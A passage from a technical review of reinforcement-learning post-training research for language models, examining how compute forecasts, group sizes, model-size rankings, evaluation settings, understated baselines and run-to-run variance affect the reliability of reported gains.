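The paper is not entirely consistent about which choices change the ceiling. The abstract lists the selection of training problems and the asynchronous training scheme among those that mainly affect speed. But in the individual experiments, dropping problems that the policy already solved at least 90% of the time raised the ceiling, and according to an appendix, the asynchronous scheme also raised it.

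Some methods also break down before their scores get near a ceiling. The GRPO recipe became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours, as more responses hit the length limit. In runs with a batch size of 768, training typically broke down once 10 to 15% of responses were cut off at the length limit. Fitting a smooth curve to the earlier scores would not predict this, but logging the share of cut-off responses would give some warning.

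### How far a forecast holds

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, avoid estimating a ceiling at all. They trained chess models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games and then used GRPO on chess puzzles. Even after 1,000 to 5,000 updates, most runs had covered only the part of the curve before it flattens. For that part they use a log-linear law:

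R(C) = R_ref + b·log₁₀(C/C_ref),

where R_ref is the fitted score at a chosen amount of compute, C_ref. Every tenfold increase in compute adds the same amount, b.

This law approximates the previous curve with a straight line in log C. At the midpoint, the slope is (A − R₀)·B·ln(10)/4, or 0.17 per tenfold increase in compute for the invented method X. Starting from 0.45 at 1,000 GPU-hours, the line predicts 0.502 at 2,000, while the curve gives 0.500. At 10,000, the line predicts 0.62 and the curve 0.57. At 100,000, the line reaches 0.80, well above the ceiling of 0.60. Doubling the compute near the midpoint therefore does little to show which law is right.

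Cheng, Huang and colleagues tested both the log-linear law and the curve with a ceiling in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (October 2026). They trained Qwen3-14B-Base once on mathematics alone and once on mathematics and code. They fitted both laws to the first 200 updates and continued training to update 350, at nearly twice the compute. The laws fitted the first 200 updates about equally well. After that, the mathematics run followed the log-linear law more closely, while the mixed run levelled off on several tests, where the curve with a ceiling was more accurate.

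Forecasts were reliable for mathematics tests and for the average across tests, but much less reliable for coding and planning. Scores on individual tests also fluctuated more than the average. The paper proves that both laws are good approximations over a limited range of compute in a simplified model of training, so a close fit is weak evidence for either law outside that range.

The forecasts in the ScaleRL study reached similarly far, to about two to three times the compute used for fitting, and the held-out problems came from the same collection as the training problems. Longer forecasts may be possible in simpler settings. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (Zheng, Lyle and colleagues, 2026) reports accurate predictions for up to a hundred times more compute in two games, Starpilot and Craftax. In the invented example, the crossing comes at 5,000 GPU-hours.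 If forecasts for a language model reach only twice the compute used for fitting, runs of 500 GPU-hours would be too short to find it, and a team would have to train both methods for about 2,500 GPU-hours before it came within range.

### Dividing a budget between prompts and responses

Crossings can also occur between two settings of the same algorithm. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, measure compute by the number of responses generated:

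C = prompts per update × responses per prompt × updates.

The experiments used about 120,000 GPU-hours to train three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and varied how C was divided among the three factors. The learning rate grew with the square root of the batch size to keep training on large batches stable and efficient.

Runs with few responses per prompt improved quickly and then levelled off, while runs with many started more slowly but ended higher. The best number of responses per prompt therefore rose with the training budget, up to a limit. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 32 prompts per update, that limit was 512 on the easier problems, which the starting model solved in 30 to 60% of attempts. Using up to 2,048 responses brought no further gain.

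On hard problems, which the starting model solved in at most 6% of attempts, the best number of responses per problem (the group size) stopped rising earlier, and 512 responses led to a lower final score. Although rare successes require more attempts, the team explains that large groups use much of the budget on problems the model never solves, while smaller groups allow more updates on those it can sometimes solve. The best group size also depends on the goal, since on hard problems larger groups were better for getting at least one of four answers right and smaller groups for getting all four right.

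On the easier problems, varying the number of prompts per update changed the validation score by 1.9%, while varying the number of responses per prompt changed it by 9.2%. On the hard problems, the changes were closer, at 2.2% and 3.1% respectively. The best number of responses per prompt depended on the size of the training set. With 6,000 problems, performance kept improving up to 512 responses, but with only 500 problems, 256 was best and 512 led to overfitting.

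The ScaleRL team found almost no effect when they varied the number of responses from 8 to 32, but they kept the total batch size fixed and tested a much narrower range, so their results do not necessarily conflict with those of the *IsoCompute Playbook*. The *IsoCompute Playbook* fitted its optimum only to checkpoints that set a new record for their compute, which favours lucky measurements. The exact optimum is therefore less certain than the trend, which appeared with all three models and also with PPO and CISPO.

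If two papers use different group sizes, that may explain part of the difference in their methods' results. Researchers with a small training budget may also get good results with 8 responses per prompt and wrongly conclude that larger groups waste compute at any budget.

### Counting successful groups

A run can also fail because it includes too few successes of the kind the model needs to learn from. In the puzzles of Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues, a model has usually seen one tool remove an obstacle, such as a key opening a chest. Occasionally the usual tool never works, and the model should switch to another after a few failures. The researchers varied how rarely the starting model made this switch.

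They call a group successful if at least one attempt in it switches tools and wins. If q is the chance that one attempt does so, a group of n attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. Adding this probability over all the groups in a run gives the expected number of successful groups, which they could calculate before training. A run had even odds of learning to switch when it had about 35 expected successful groups. One run in ten learned with about 10, and nine in ten with about 80.

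To see why the number of groups matters, suppose a run has 102,400 attempts, the new action can win on one problem in 20, and each attempt at such a problem has a 1% chance of winning with it.

| Attempts per group | Groups where the action can win | Expected winning attempts | Expected successful groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1,280 | 51 | 50 |
| 256 | 20 | 51 | 18 |

Runs with small groups and runs with large groups should produce the same number of wins from the same total number of attempts, but with large groups many of the wins fall in the same group, where a second win adds little to the first. In the real experiment, which kept the total number of attempts the same, 9 of 10 runs learned to switch with groups of 4, compared with 1 of 10 with groups of 256.

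The number of distinct problems does not predict whether a run will learn. Showing the same 400 problems eight times each instead of once raised the number of runs that learned from 1 out of 10 to all 10. The study tested the original recipe and twelve variations that changed the optimiser, learning rate, model size or form of GRPO. In all thirteen settings, the number of successful groups predicted learning better than the number of problems or attempts.

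These results suggest that a method that fails in a small run may still work. When the starting model rarely switched tools, none of 90 runs learned to do it. At one of those levels of rarity, 15 of 20 runs learned when given four or eight times the budget. Near the threshold, most runs learned either all nine tested rules or none. If two methods each have a 50% chance of learning, half of all comparisons with one run per method will show one succeeding and the other failing.

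The preference for small groups here fits the low-budget results in the *IsoCompute Playbook*. At larger budgets, most runs may already have enough successful groups, and the more precise updates from large groups become more useful. But the threshold of 35 is specific to these puzzles and very small models. No one has shown that the count predicts learning in a large pretrained model.

### Rankings that change with model size

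Researchers often test methods on small models and hope that the ranking will hold for large ones. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) tested this with eight algorithms and Qwen2.5 models of 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. All the models trained on grade-school mathematics problems with the same software and learning rate. The full project took about 240 runs and about 235 GPU-hours.

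One of the eight algorithms is supervised fine-tuning on model solutions. DPO, IPO, KTO and SimPO learn from stored responses labelled as better or worse, without sampling new ones during training. Unlike the other three, SimPO uses no reference model and divides each response's log-probability by its length. SGRPO, GSPO and CISPO are variants of GRPO.

| Accuracy on GSM8K (%) | 0.5B | 1.5B | 7B |
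|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 19.6 | 31.2 | 75.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 34.0 | 54.4 ± 0.6 | 76.4 |
| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 ± 0.6 | 83.9 |
| IPO | 34.5 | 52.2 ± 0.2 | 81.4 |
| KTO | 33.8 | 51.2 ± 1.8 | 80.2 |
| SimPO | 26.1 | 38.7 ± 1.8 | 85.8 |
| SGRPO | 32.5 | 58.0 ± 0.6 | Not run |
| GSPO | 19.9 | 39.6 | Not run |
| CISPO | 0.2 | 5.2 | Not run |

The ± values are standard deviations over three training seeds. SimPO trailed supervised fine-tuning by 15.7 points at 1.5 billion parameters and led it by 9.4 at 7 billion. Li calls the change in ranking a complete reversal, although IPO stayed ahead of KTO. SGRPO was the best method at 1.5 billion parameters, but Li did not run any GRPO variants at 3 or 7 billion. The study therefore shows a reversal among methods that learn from stored responses, but not whether reinforcement learning would have kept its lead at those sizes.

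The 7-billion-parameter results are also harder to interpret. A software error had made runs with different seeds identical. After fixing it, Li repeated the 1.5-billion-parameter runs with three seeds and the 3-billion-parameter runs with one or two, but the 7-billion-parameter models have no usable measure of variation. SimPO's 2.0-point lead over DPO is about one standard deviation of DPO's scores at 3 billion parameters.

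Li trained the 7-billion-parameter model with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed, whereas the main experiments with smaller models updated all the weights. To check whether this mattered, Li trained the 3-billion-parameter model both ways and found little difference. Supervised fine-tuning, for example, scored 18.4% one way and 18.0% the other. This makes LoRA a less likely explanation for differences between the 7-billion-parameter results and the others, but the check took place under unusual conditions. The scoring program accepted only answers in a particular format, and the 3-billion-parameter starting model scored 10.7% under this rule, compared with 62.9% under a more flexible one.

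Answer formatting may account for most of the reversal. At 7 billion parameters, SimPO scored 4.9 points higher with strict scoring than with flexible scoring, while supervised fine-tuning scored 3.9 points lower because of badly formatted answers. With flexible scoring, SimPO would therefore score about 80.9% and supervised fine-tuning about 80.3%, reducing SimPO's lead from 9.4 points to 0.6.

The ranking also depended on the test. On MATH, a harder set of 5,000 problems, the five methods Li compared at 1.5 billion parameters differed by only 0.54 points, and SimPO came second. Differences that small are within the noise for a test of this size, so the methods were roughly tied.

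CISPO's collapse is another reason not to treat the table as a general ranking. CISPO was the preferred loss in ScaleRL, but in this study it left the 0.5-billion-parameter model with almost no correct answers. The two studies differ in implementation, model size and training length, and a single learning rate may suit some methods better than others.

The ranking of reward designs can also change with model size. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models to plan trips by looking up flights, hotels and other information. A plan succeeds only if it meets every constraint, such as the budget. All the runs used GRPO and the same 1,000 training requests.

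| Success rate (%) by reward | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial credit for individual checks | 33.1 | 47.0 | 62.8 |
| Credit for meeting all checks of one type | 30.1 | 48.2 | 58.9 |
| Credit only for complete success | 33.8 | 46.6 | 60.9 |
| Staged, from partial credit to complete success | 34.9 | 49.9 | 57.0 |

The staged reward scored highest for the two smaller models and lowest for the largest. Its 1.1-point lead at 1.5 billion parameters was well within sampling error for 1,000 test requests, but its 5.8-point deficit at 7 billion was larger than sampling error would usually produce. The table gives one score per setting, so variation between training runs could still explain part of either gap.

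For the 7-billion-parameter model, partial credit was the best reward for planning but the worst on seven question-answering tests. The model trained with it averaged 36.7% on those tests, down from 41.9% before reinforcement learning. The reward that works best on the training task can therefore be a poor choice for a model that will also be used on other tasks.

### PPO with learned rewards on very small models

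Haque, Islam and Karray (2026), in *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents*, tested PPO at an even smaller scale. They tested fifteen configurations, combining five models of 70 to 410 million parameters with three text collections (children's stories, news and encyclopedia articles). Each PPO run had 250 steps of 32 responses, or 8,000 in total. By comparison, the first 1,000 updates of a typical ScaleRL run, which the ScaleRL team left out of its fits, used about 770,000 responses.

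The reward models learned to prefer original text over text that the researchers had cut short, shuffled or paired with the wrong prompt. After PPO, the average learned reward was significantly higher in three configurations and significantly lower in one:

| Model and text | Change in learned reward | Estimated win rate against the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M, stories | +1.36 | 59.9% |
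| SmolLM2-360M, stories | +0.72 | 59.7% |
| SmolLM2-360M, encyclopedia | +0.27 | 56.5% |
| Pythia-410M, encyclopedia | −1.04 | 39.9% |

The other eleven changes were not significant. The significance test accounts for variation between the 200 test prompts but not between training runs. The researchers did not repeat the runs, so the significant results could still depend on the training seed.

If PPO had no effect, fifteen tests at the 5% level would produce 0.75 false positives on average. The two gains on stories and the loss would remain significant after correcting for fifteen tests, but the third gain, with a 95% interval from 0.04 to 0.50, would not.

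PPO was trained to maximise the same reward model that supplied the scores, so the gains are in the proxy reward and may not reflect better writing. After training, SmolLM2-360M's encyclopedia text used more varied words, but its word overlap with the reference text fell from 0.206 to 0.141. A good continuation may differ from the reference, so lower overlap doesn't necessarily mean worse writing. Without human ratings, the experiment can't establish whether the writing improved.

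Haque and colleagues suggest that PPO works at this scale only if the starting model already writes fluently, with a perplexity below 20, and the reward is informative. All gains above 0.2 came from models below that limit. But the researchers chose the limit after seeing the results, and none of the five models improved on news, including three that met it. An uninformative reward could explain the news results, but they report no independent measure of how informative each reward was.

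They also found that some versions of common training software silently froze the LoRA matrices, so PPO ran normally while the policy never changed. In a test with the smallest model, the change in reward was exactly zero. Anyone who gets a null result can check for this fault in minutes by comparing the weights before and after a few updates.

### Checks for a small budget

A team should plot the test score at regular intervals for every method, preferably with compute on a logarithmic axis. A single final score does not show whether the gap between two methods was growing or shrinking. In the invented example, method X leads by 0.04 at both 500 and 2,000 GPU-hours, but its lead is growing at the first point and shrinking at the second. The plot should include failed runs, because a collapse after the last successful checkpoint is also a result.

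Methods need to be compared at equal compute, and the number of updates is a poor measure of compute when one method, such as DAPO, generates extra responses per update. GPU-hours cover all the work but also depend on how efficient the software is. The number of responses doesn't depend on the software, but it counts a 500-token answer the same as a 10,000-token one. If the ranking changes depending on whether results are plotted against GPU-hours, responses or tokens, a paper should show more than one plot. Li's comparison used equal training data, but the GRPO variants also had to generate responses and ran on two processors instead of one.

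If there is enough compute for longer runs, extending the best two methods is usually more informative than adding a third. If another method's curve is rising fastest at the end, that method is worth extending too, because one that starts slowly but eventually scores high may not yet be in the top two. At 21 GPU-hours per 100 updates, taking two runs from 100 to 1,000 updates would take about 380 more GPU-hours. A longer run can also change which other settings are best, such as whether a KL penalty helps. If the extension would take too much compute, a curve fitted to the existing results may roughly predict performance at about twice the compute, but only if the run is stable and the test is close to the training task.

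The conclusion of a short experiment on a small model should state the model size and training budget. Such an experiment can support the claim that X scored higher than Y with a 1.5-billion-parameter model after 300 updates of 512 responses, but the claim that X is a better training method would need evidence from longer runs and larger models.

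## Small test sets, evaluation settings and understated baselines

The same trained model can get different test scores depending on which questions the test contains, the random choices the model makes while answering, and settings such as the prompt and the length limit. If those settings suit the trained model better than the starting model, the reported gain is too large.

### How precise is a test score?

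When a model answers each of n questions once and gets a fraction p right, the standard error of its score is √(p(1−p)/n). At 30% on 30 questions, the size of an AIME test, the standard error is 8.4 points. At 80% on 500 questions, the size of MATH-500, it is 1.8 points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors each way, so a score of 30% on AIME is compatible with a true accuracy from 14% to 46%.

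Part of this error comes from luck in individual answers and part from the choice of questions. Let pᵢ be the chance that the model answers question i correctly, and k the number of answers it gives to each question. The squared standard error is then

(average of pᵢ(1−pᵢ))/(nk) + (variance of pᵢ)/n.

Only the term for luck in the answers contains k. Suppose a 30-question test has ten questions that the model solves 80% of the time, ten that it solves 10% of the time and ten that it never solves. Its average accuracy is 30%, and the standard errors in points are:

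| Answers per question | From sampling answers | From the choice of questions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3 | 6.5 | 8.4 |
| 10 | 1.7 | 6.5 | 6.7 |
| 32 | 0.9 | 6.5 | 6.6 |

Averaging 32 answers per question nearly removes the random variation between answers, but most of the total error remains because another 30 questions of the same kind might have been easier or harder. Only the error from sampling answers matters for a claim about accuracy on AIME 2024 itself, but both errors matter for a claim about competition mathematics. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation* (2026) therefore uses questions, not individual answers, as the units in its significance tests.

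Adding questions reduces both errors. In *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models*, Qwen3-1.7B's score on one 30-question test ranged from 20.4% to 27.1% across three evaluation seeds, while its average over four such tests ranged only from 34.0% to 35.3%.

Gains equivalent to one AIME question still appear as headline results. In *Does Scaling Reinforcement Learning Really Require More Training?*, Yang, Fan and colleagues (October 2026) merged two checkpoints of one training run and reported 54.17% on AIME 2024, against 50.83% for the best of 19 ordinary checkpoints. With four answers to each question, that is 65 correct answers out of 120 instead of 61. The merged model also beat both of its source checkpoints on all nine mathematics tests, which is a stronger result, although its average lead over the better one was only 2.1 points.

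### Scoring the same weights again

Hochlehnert and colleagues tested nine reasoning models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters on AIME 2024 (30 questions), AMC 2023 (40 questions) and MATH-500, using 20 evaluation seeds for each model. They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between seeds. The 15-point figure may be a range between the lowest and highest scores, because independent answers to 30 questions should not give a standard deviation much above 9 points.

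Even a 5-point spread is more than one AIME question is worth. Averaging ten runs reduces it to about 1.6 points, which is why the team advises using at least ten. When they resampled their own results, the average was very unstable with one run, still unstable with two and much steadier with ten. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), six evaluations of one trained model on AIME 2025 gave scores from 20.4% to 23.3%.

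Running more seeds does not correct for poorly chosen settings. Temperature controls how often a model picks less likely tokens, and top-p restricts the choice to the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to a set total. When Hochlehnert and colleagues varied temperature from 0 to 1, a model's average score changed by up to 15 points. Varying top-p changed it by up to 8 points. Higher temperatures tended to give better peak accuracy but less stable scores, while a higher top-p generally improved accuracy without reducing stability.

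The processor can also affect scores. Processors round intermediate results differently, and when two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model outputs and therefore the rest of the answer. Across five computing clusters, the AIME 2024 score of one 1.5-billion-parameter model varied by up to 8 points, and that of a 7-billion-parameter model by up to 6. Some of this variation is probably sampling noise, since with ten seeds per cluster and a standard deviation of 5 points, chance alone would put the best and worst of five averages about 4 points apart.

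Shorter limits on answer length lowered accuracy sharply, especially on problems that need long solutions. Instruction-tuned models did best with a mathematics prompt in their own chat format and worse with the bare question. Changing the evaluation software made no difference to one model's score and a 4.5-point difference to another's, but with only three seeds each, that difference could be due to chance.

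### Which gains survived re-evaluation

Hochlehnert and colleagues then tested published models under one set of rules, with ten seeds for AIME and settings tuned for each model. Many of these 2025 models started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model trained on answers from the much larger DeepSeek-R1. Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) later re-evaluated some of the same models in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, using 32 answers per question.

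| Accuracy (%) | AIME 2024, as reported | AIME 2024, Hochlehnert and colleagues | AIME 2024, Tu and colleagues | AIME 2025, Hochlehnert and colleagues | AIME 2025, Tu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 28.7 | 31.2 | 22.3 | 24.1 |
| Open-RS3 | 46.7 | 29.7 | 30.9 | 24.7 | 24.8 |
| STILL-3 | 39.3 | 34.7 | 31.5 | 24.0 | 25.0 |
| II-Thought | 34.2 | 32.0 | – | 24.0 | – |
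| FastCuRL | 43.1 | 36.3 | – | 27.0 | – |
| DeepScaleR | 43.1 | 37.0 | 38.5 | 30.3 | 30.5 |

Open-RS3's gain disappeared in both re-evaluations. STILL-3 gained 6.0 points in one and 0.3 in the other, so its improvement remains uncertain even after testing with ten seeds under careful rules. DeepScaleR scored lower than its developers had reported, but its gain of 6 to 8 points held in both re-evaluations and on both years' questions.

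Hochlehnert and colleagues also argue that the improvements are not significant because they fall within the range of scores the starting model gets under different seeds. This test is too strict because it compares an average of ten runs with the spread of single runs, which is about three times as wide as the uncertainty of the average. FastCuRL's gain of 7.6 points on AIME 2024 is more than three standard errors, so the model is very probably better on those 30 questions. It gained 4.7 points on AIME 2025.

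Models trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B showed a sharper contrast between the years. LIMR and Oat-Zero gained 10.0 and 7.3 points on AIME 2024, but on AIME 2025 one lost 0.9 points and the other gained 0.1. The team describes this as overfitting. Leaked questions could produce the same pattern, and AIME 2025 may also have been too hard to show progress, since the starting model solved fewer than three of its 30 questions on average. On MATH-500, the two models gained 12.2 and 15.1 points, far more than evaluation noise could explain.

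Stronger training recipes have improved models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, contrary to the pessimistic conclusion about such models. Tu and colleagues measured gains of 13.7 points on AIME 2024 and 12.2 on AIME 2025 for Skywork-OR1-7B. The second version of NVIDIA's 1.5-billion-parameter Nemotron model gained 20.6 and 8.9. Reported scores were also not always too high, since the DAPO model scored 51.6 on AIME 2024 and its developers had reported 50.

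### Starting models scored too low

An understated starting score inflates a gain even when the trained model's score is accurate. In *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu (2025) examined seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning. They compared the starting scores in each paper with those in Alibaba's releases or in the re-evaluation by Hochlehnert and colleagues, without rerunning any models. In most of the papers, the starting scores were so low that the real improvement was unclear, and in quite a few cases the trained model did worse than a properly tested starting model.

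The researchers whose analysis is summarised in Baobao Algorithm Notes' *Do Recent LLM‑RL Papers Overstate Their Gains?* suspect that understated baselines have ordinary causes, such as a prompt that did not suit the model, a program that failed to find the answer in the text, the wrong temperature or too short a length limit. In one of the summary's examples, a paper rewarded a model for being confident, but the untrained model had mostly failed to follow the answer format of a grade-school mathematics test. With the usual answer box, the untrained model scored higher than the trained one. Other papers used temperatures of 0 or 0.1, which may have lowered the starting scores.

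The best-known case is Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model that improved with random rewards. Shao and colleagues gave it a starting score of 49.4% on MATH-500, while Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 64.3%. Another paper trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a single example and reported an even larger gain. The table recalculates the gains from the higher starting scores. (Tu and colleagues call their test simply "MATH", so their figures may not be exactly comparable.)

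| Training | Reported start | Score after training | Reported gain | Start and gain, using Hochlehnert and colleagues | Start and gain, using Tu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, random rewards | 49.4 | 70.8 | 21.4 | 64.3, gain 6.5 | 67.7, gain 3.1 |
| 7B, correct rewards | 49.4 | 78.5 | 29.1 | 64.3, gain 14.2 | 67.7, gain 10.8 |
| 1.5B, one example | 36.0 | 73.6 | 37.6 | 51.7, gain 21.9 | 66.7, gain 6.9 |

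With a baseline of 64.3%, rewarding a filled-in answer box for 300 steps produces a loss of about 1 point instead of the original 13.8-point gain. Incorrect rewards would still add about 9 points.

These corrections compare a starting score from one setup with a final score from another. Better settings might have raised the trained model's score too, in which case the corrected gains are too small. Chandak and colleagues acknowledge that some of the official scores come from few-shot prompts, which include worked examples, while the trained models answered without any. They argue that a method said to improve reasoning should at least beat few-shot prompting, which requires no training.

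Other experiments that measured both scores in the same setup support the correction for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. In the random-reward runs by Chen and colleagues described earlier, the model's accuracy rose from 64% to 70%, close to the corrected gain of 6.5 points in the table. With correct rewards, SimpleRL-Zoo and Oat-Zero gained 12.6 and 15.1 points in tests by Hochlehnert and colleagues, compared with the corrected gain of 14.2. After the correction, roughly half of the original gain from correct rewards remains, and a little under a third of the gain from random rewards.

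The Spurious Rewards team responded in June 2025 that their results held across several prompts. They also found that meaningless placeholder text raised the untrained model's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points over Qwen's default prompt, and that it beat the prompt Hochlehnert and colleagues had used. That increase required no training and is nearly as large as the whole gain reported from random rewards, so it supports the critics as much as the team. The February 2026 revision of the paper still reports the original gains, but its abstract says that large gains from random rewards need not reflect better abilities.

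### Learning the format, or learning to finish

Many scoring programs look for the final answer in a particular place, such as a box at the end of the response. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, October 2026) measured how much this contributes to gains outside mathematics. Lyu gave multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge to four released 7-billion-parameter models trained on mathematics and to their starting models. Lyu then scored the same responses with two kinds of program: existing ones copied from public code, most of which look in the box first, and a new one that also accepts an answer stated in the text.

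The average gain was 22.5 points when measured with the existing programs and 4.0 with the new one. So about 82% of the 22.5 points came from where the models wrote their answers. The share was 77% when language models, rather than the new program, read the responses. Even when the prompt asked for the answer in a box, 79% of the gain came from format.

The result does not extend to every test or model. On free-form mathematics questions, the models boxed almost all the answers that the new program could read, both before and after training, and the gain from format was close to zero under programs that read only the box. The gain from format was also near zero for a 32-billion-parameter model trained with another recipe. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) had a language model classify every wrong answer on MATH-500 and found few format errors. The gains on that test came from fewer reasoning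 errors.

A length limit can have a similar effect, since reinforcement learning can teach a model to finish in time. In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang (2026) breaks accuracy into the share of answers a model finishes multiplied by the share of finished answers that are right. Suppose training raises the first share from 50% to 80% and the second from 80% to 85%. Accuracy then rises from 40% to 68%. Of this 28-point gain, 25.5 points (0.30 × 0.85) come from finishing more answers and 2.5 points (0.50 × 0.05) from better answers.

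Yang compared 20 released models with their starting models on physics and mathematics. With limits of about 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, differences in how often the models finished their answers accounted for 82% of the change in accuracy. On problems where the trained models had gained by finishing more often within 4,000 tokens, they scored 68% and the starting models 44%, but the starting models reached 80% with 64,000 tokens. Accuracy on finished answers also rose in all 16 models whose starting models already finished at least 93% of their physics answers within the length limit used in training.

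Whether learning a format counts as an improvement depends on the claim. If a company's software can read only boxed answers, a model that reliably boxes its answers is more useful, and one that finishes within the limit is cheaper to run, so the whole gain supports a claim that the model works better in that system. The format gain does not support a claim that training improved reasoning, or that skill in mathematics carried over to science, because the starting model was already giving the same answers. A claim about a new reward also requires comparing it with a simple format reward or a few worked examples in the prompt, since either might produce the same gain with fewer resources.

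### Checks for the evaluation

A team should tune the prompt, temperature and length limit as carefully for the starting model as for the trained one. It should try the same options for both, choose among them on separate validation questions, and only then run the test. If ten prompts are equally good and each score has a standard error of 1.6 points, picking the highest test score inflates the result by about 2.5 points. Reporting both models under one shared prompt also shows readers how much of the gain depends on the tuning.

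Publishing every response lets others check the scoring without running the models again. Lyu needed only stored outputs and an ordinary processor to separate changes in format from better answers. Chandak and colleagues also ask for the trained weights to be published, so that others can test both models under better settings.

New questions reduce the risk that either model has seen the answers. *PRISM* (2026) tested two models on AIME 2026, which was published after all the paper's training runs had ended. During reinforcement learning, one model improved from about 33% to 37% and the other from about 30% to 38%. These gains agree with the earlier results, but they amount to only one or two questions and are weak evidence alone. New questions also need variety. *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, by Chen, Zhang and colleagues, found that training on a benchmark's training questions gave nearly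 the same score as training directly on its test questions. A good score on new questions of the same kind may therefore be a poor predictor of performance on other kinds.

Comparing models question by question removes much of the error from the choice of questions, because a question that is hard for one model is usually hard for the other. Suppose model A gets 400 of 500 questions right and model B gets 410. If B corrects 15 of A's mistakes and makes 5 new ones, a two-sided sign test on those 20 questions gives a p-value of about 0.04. If B corrects 82 mistakes and makes 72 new ones, the p-value is about 0.47. The overall scores are 80% and 82% in both cases, so readers cannot tell the cases apart if a paper reports only those scores.

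With several answers per question, the team can average each model's scores on each question, subtract one model's average from the other's, and divide the standard deviation of these differences by √n, where n is the number of questions, to get the standard error. If the differences on a 30-question test have a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error is 3.7 points, and a gain would have to exceed about 7 points to be clearly distinguishable from noise. More answers per question reduce the standard error only until the remaining variation comes from real differences between questions. Even a clear result applies only to the two sets of weights tested, since retraining either model with another seed could change the gap.

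## Variation between training runs and the number of runs a claim needs

A question-by-question test can correctly detect a difference between two trained models and still mislead readers about the methods that produced them. In *When Correct Solutions Repeat*, the team trained GRPO and its rarity-weighted variant with seed 42, then compared them on 90 AIME problems, sampling 256 answers per problem from each model. The variant gave more correct answers on 29 problems and fewer on 15 (sign test, p = 0.049). It averaged 2.52 more correct answers per problem, with a 95% interval from 1.14 to 4.09. This one-point gain in pass@1 turned into small losses when the team trained both methods with two other seeds.

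A claim about a training method is about the models the method would produce if someone ran it again, so more training runs provide more evidence for the claim.

### Separating training variation from testing variation

Suppose the true accuracies of models trained by one method have a standard deviation of σ_run, and a single test of a model adds an error with a standard deviation of σ_test. If a team trains R models and tests each one m times, the standard error of the average score is

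√(σ_run²/R + σ_test²/(Rm)).

If the standard deviation is 3 points between training runs (σ_run) and 4 points between tests of the same model (σ_test), testing one model once gives a standard error of 5 points. Testing that model 16 times reduces the standard error to 3.2 points, but more tests cannot bring it below 3. Training four models and testing each four times also takes 16 tests, and gives a standard error of 1.8 points.

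A team can estimate σ_test by testing one model repeatedly. The scores of separately trained models, each tested once, have a variance of σ_run² + σ_test², so subtracting σ_test² leaves σ_run².

### How many runs a gain needs

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (the full title of *What Broke & Why*), applies a standard power calculation to training runs. The number of runs needed per method is

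n = 2(z_α/2 + z_power)²σ²/Δ²,

where Δ is the true gain and σ is the standard deviation of scores between separate runs of the same method, including testing noise. For a two-sided test at the 5% level, z_α/2 is 1.96. For an 80% chance of detecting the gain, z_power is 0.84.

The formula follows from the standard error of the difference between two averages of n runs, which is σ√(2/n). The observed difference must exceed 1.96 standard errors to count as significant. For this to happen 80% of the time, the true gain must be 0.84 standard errors above that threshold, so Δ = 2.80·σ√(2/n). Solving for n gives the formula.

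In Verma's experiments, σ was about 5 points. The first column of results below repeats his calculation, and the other two show the effects of pairing runs and halving σ.

| True gain | Runs per method, σ = 5 | With paired runs, correlation 0.5 | With σ = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 16 | 8 | 4 |
| 3 points | 44 | 22 | 11 |
| 2 points | 99 | 50 | 25 |

Halving the gain quadruples the number of runs. (The smallest numbers in the table are slightly too low, because a team with only a few runs also has to estimate σ from them.)

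Studies with too few runs also exaggerate the gains they detect. With three runs per method and σ = 5, a difference must reach about 8 points to be significant. If the true gain is 2 points, any significant result in its favour will be at least about four times the true gain.

Verma warns against substituting other kinds of spread for σ. Scores at successive checkpoints of one run vary for different reasons than scores from separate runs, and a test's sampling error comes from the test itself. Using either to calculate how many runs are needed can give a number that has little to do with the real uncertainty.

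Reducing σ can take less compute than adding runs. In one of Verma's comparisons, models with weights compressed to 4 bits had about a third of the run-to-run standard deviation of models in 16-bit precision, so the same claim needed about 6 or 7 runs instead of 56. However, a method's advantage in the compressed setup may not carry over to 16-bit precision. Testing each model on more questions also reduces σ, but only the part that comes from testing.

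### Paired runs

If two methods share a seed, a starting model or a reward model, some of the random variation may affect both equally and cancel in the difference between their scores. If the paired scores have a correlation of ρ, pairing multiplies the number of runs needed by 1 − ρ, so a correlation of 0.5 halves the number and a negative correlation increases it.

Training two methods with the same seed may produce little correlation between their results, because their updates soon differ and lead to different responses. The correlation is also hard to estimate from a few runs. Across the three pairs of runs in *When Correct Solutions Repeat*, it is 0.97 for pass@256 and almost exactly −1 for pass@1, but three pairs are far too few to distinguish either value from chance.

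Reusing a seed does not necessarily reproduce a run. The team trained GRPO with seed 42 once for the main comparison and again for an ablation, and the two models scored 41.7% and 37.8% at pass@128. Part of this gap may be testing noise, but two runs with the same seed should still be counted as separate runs.

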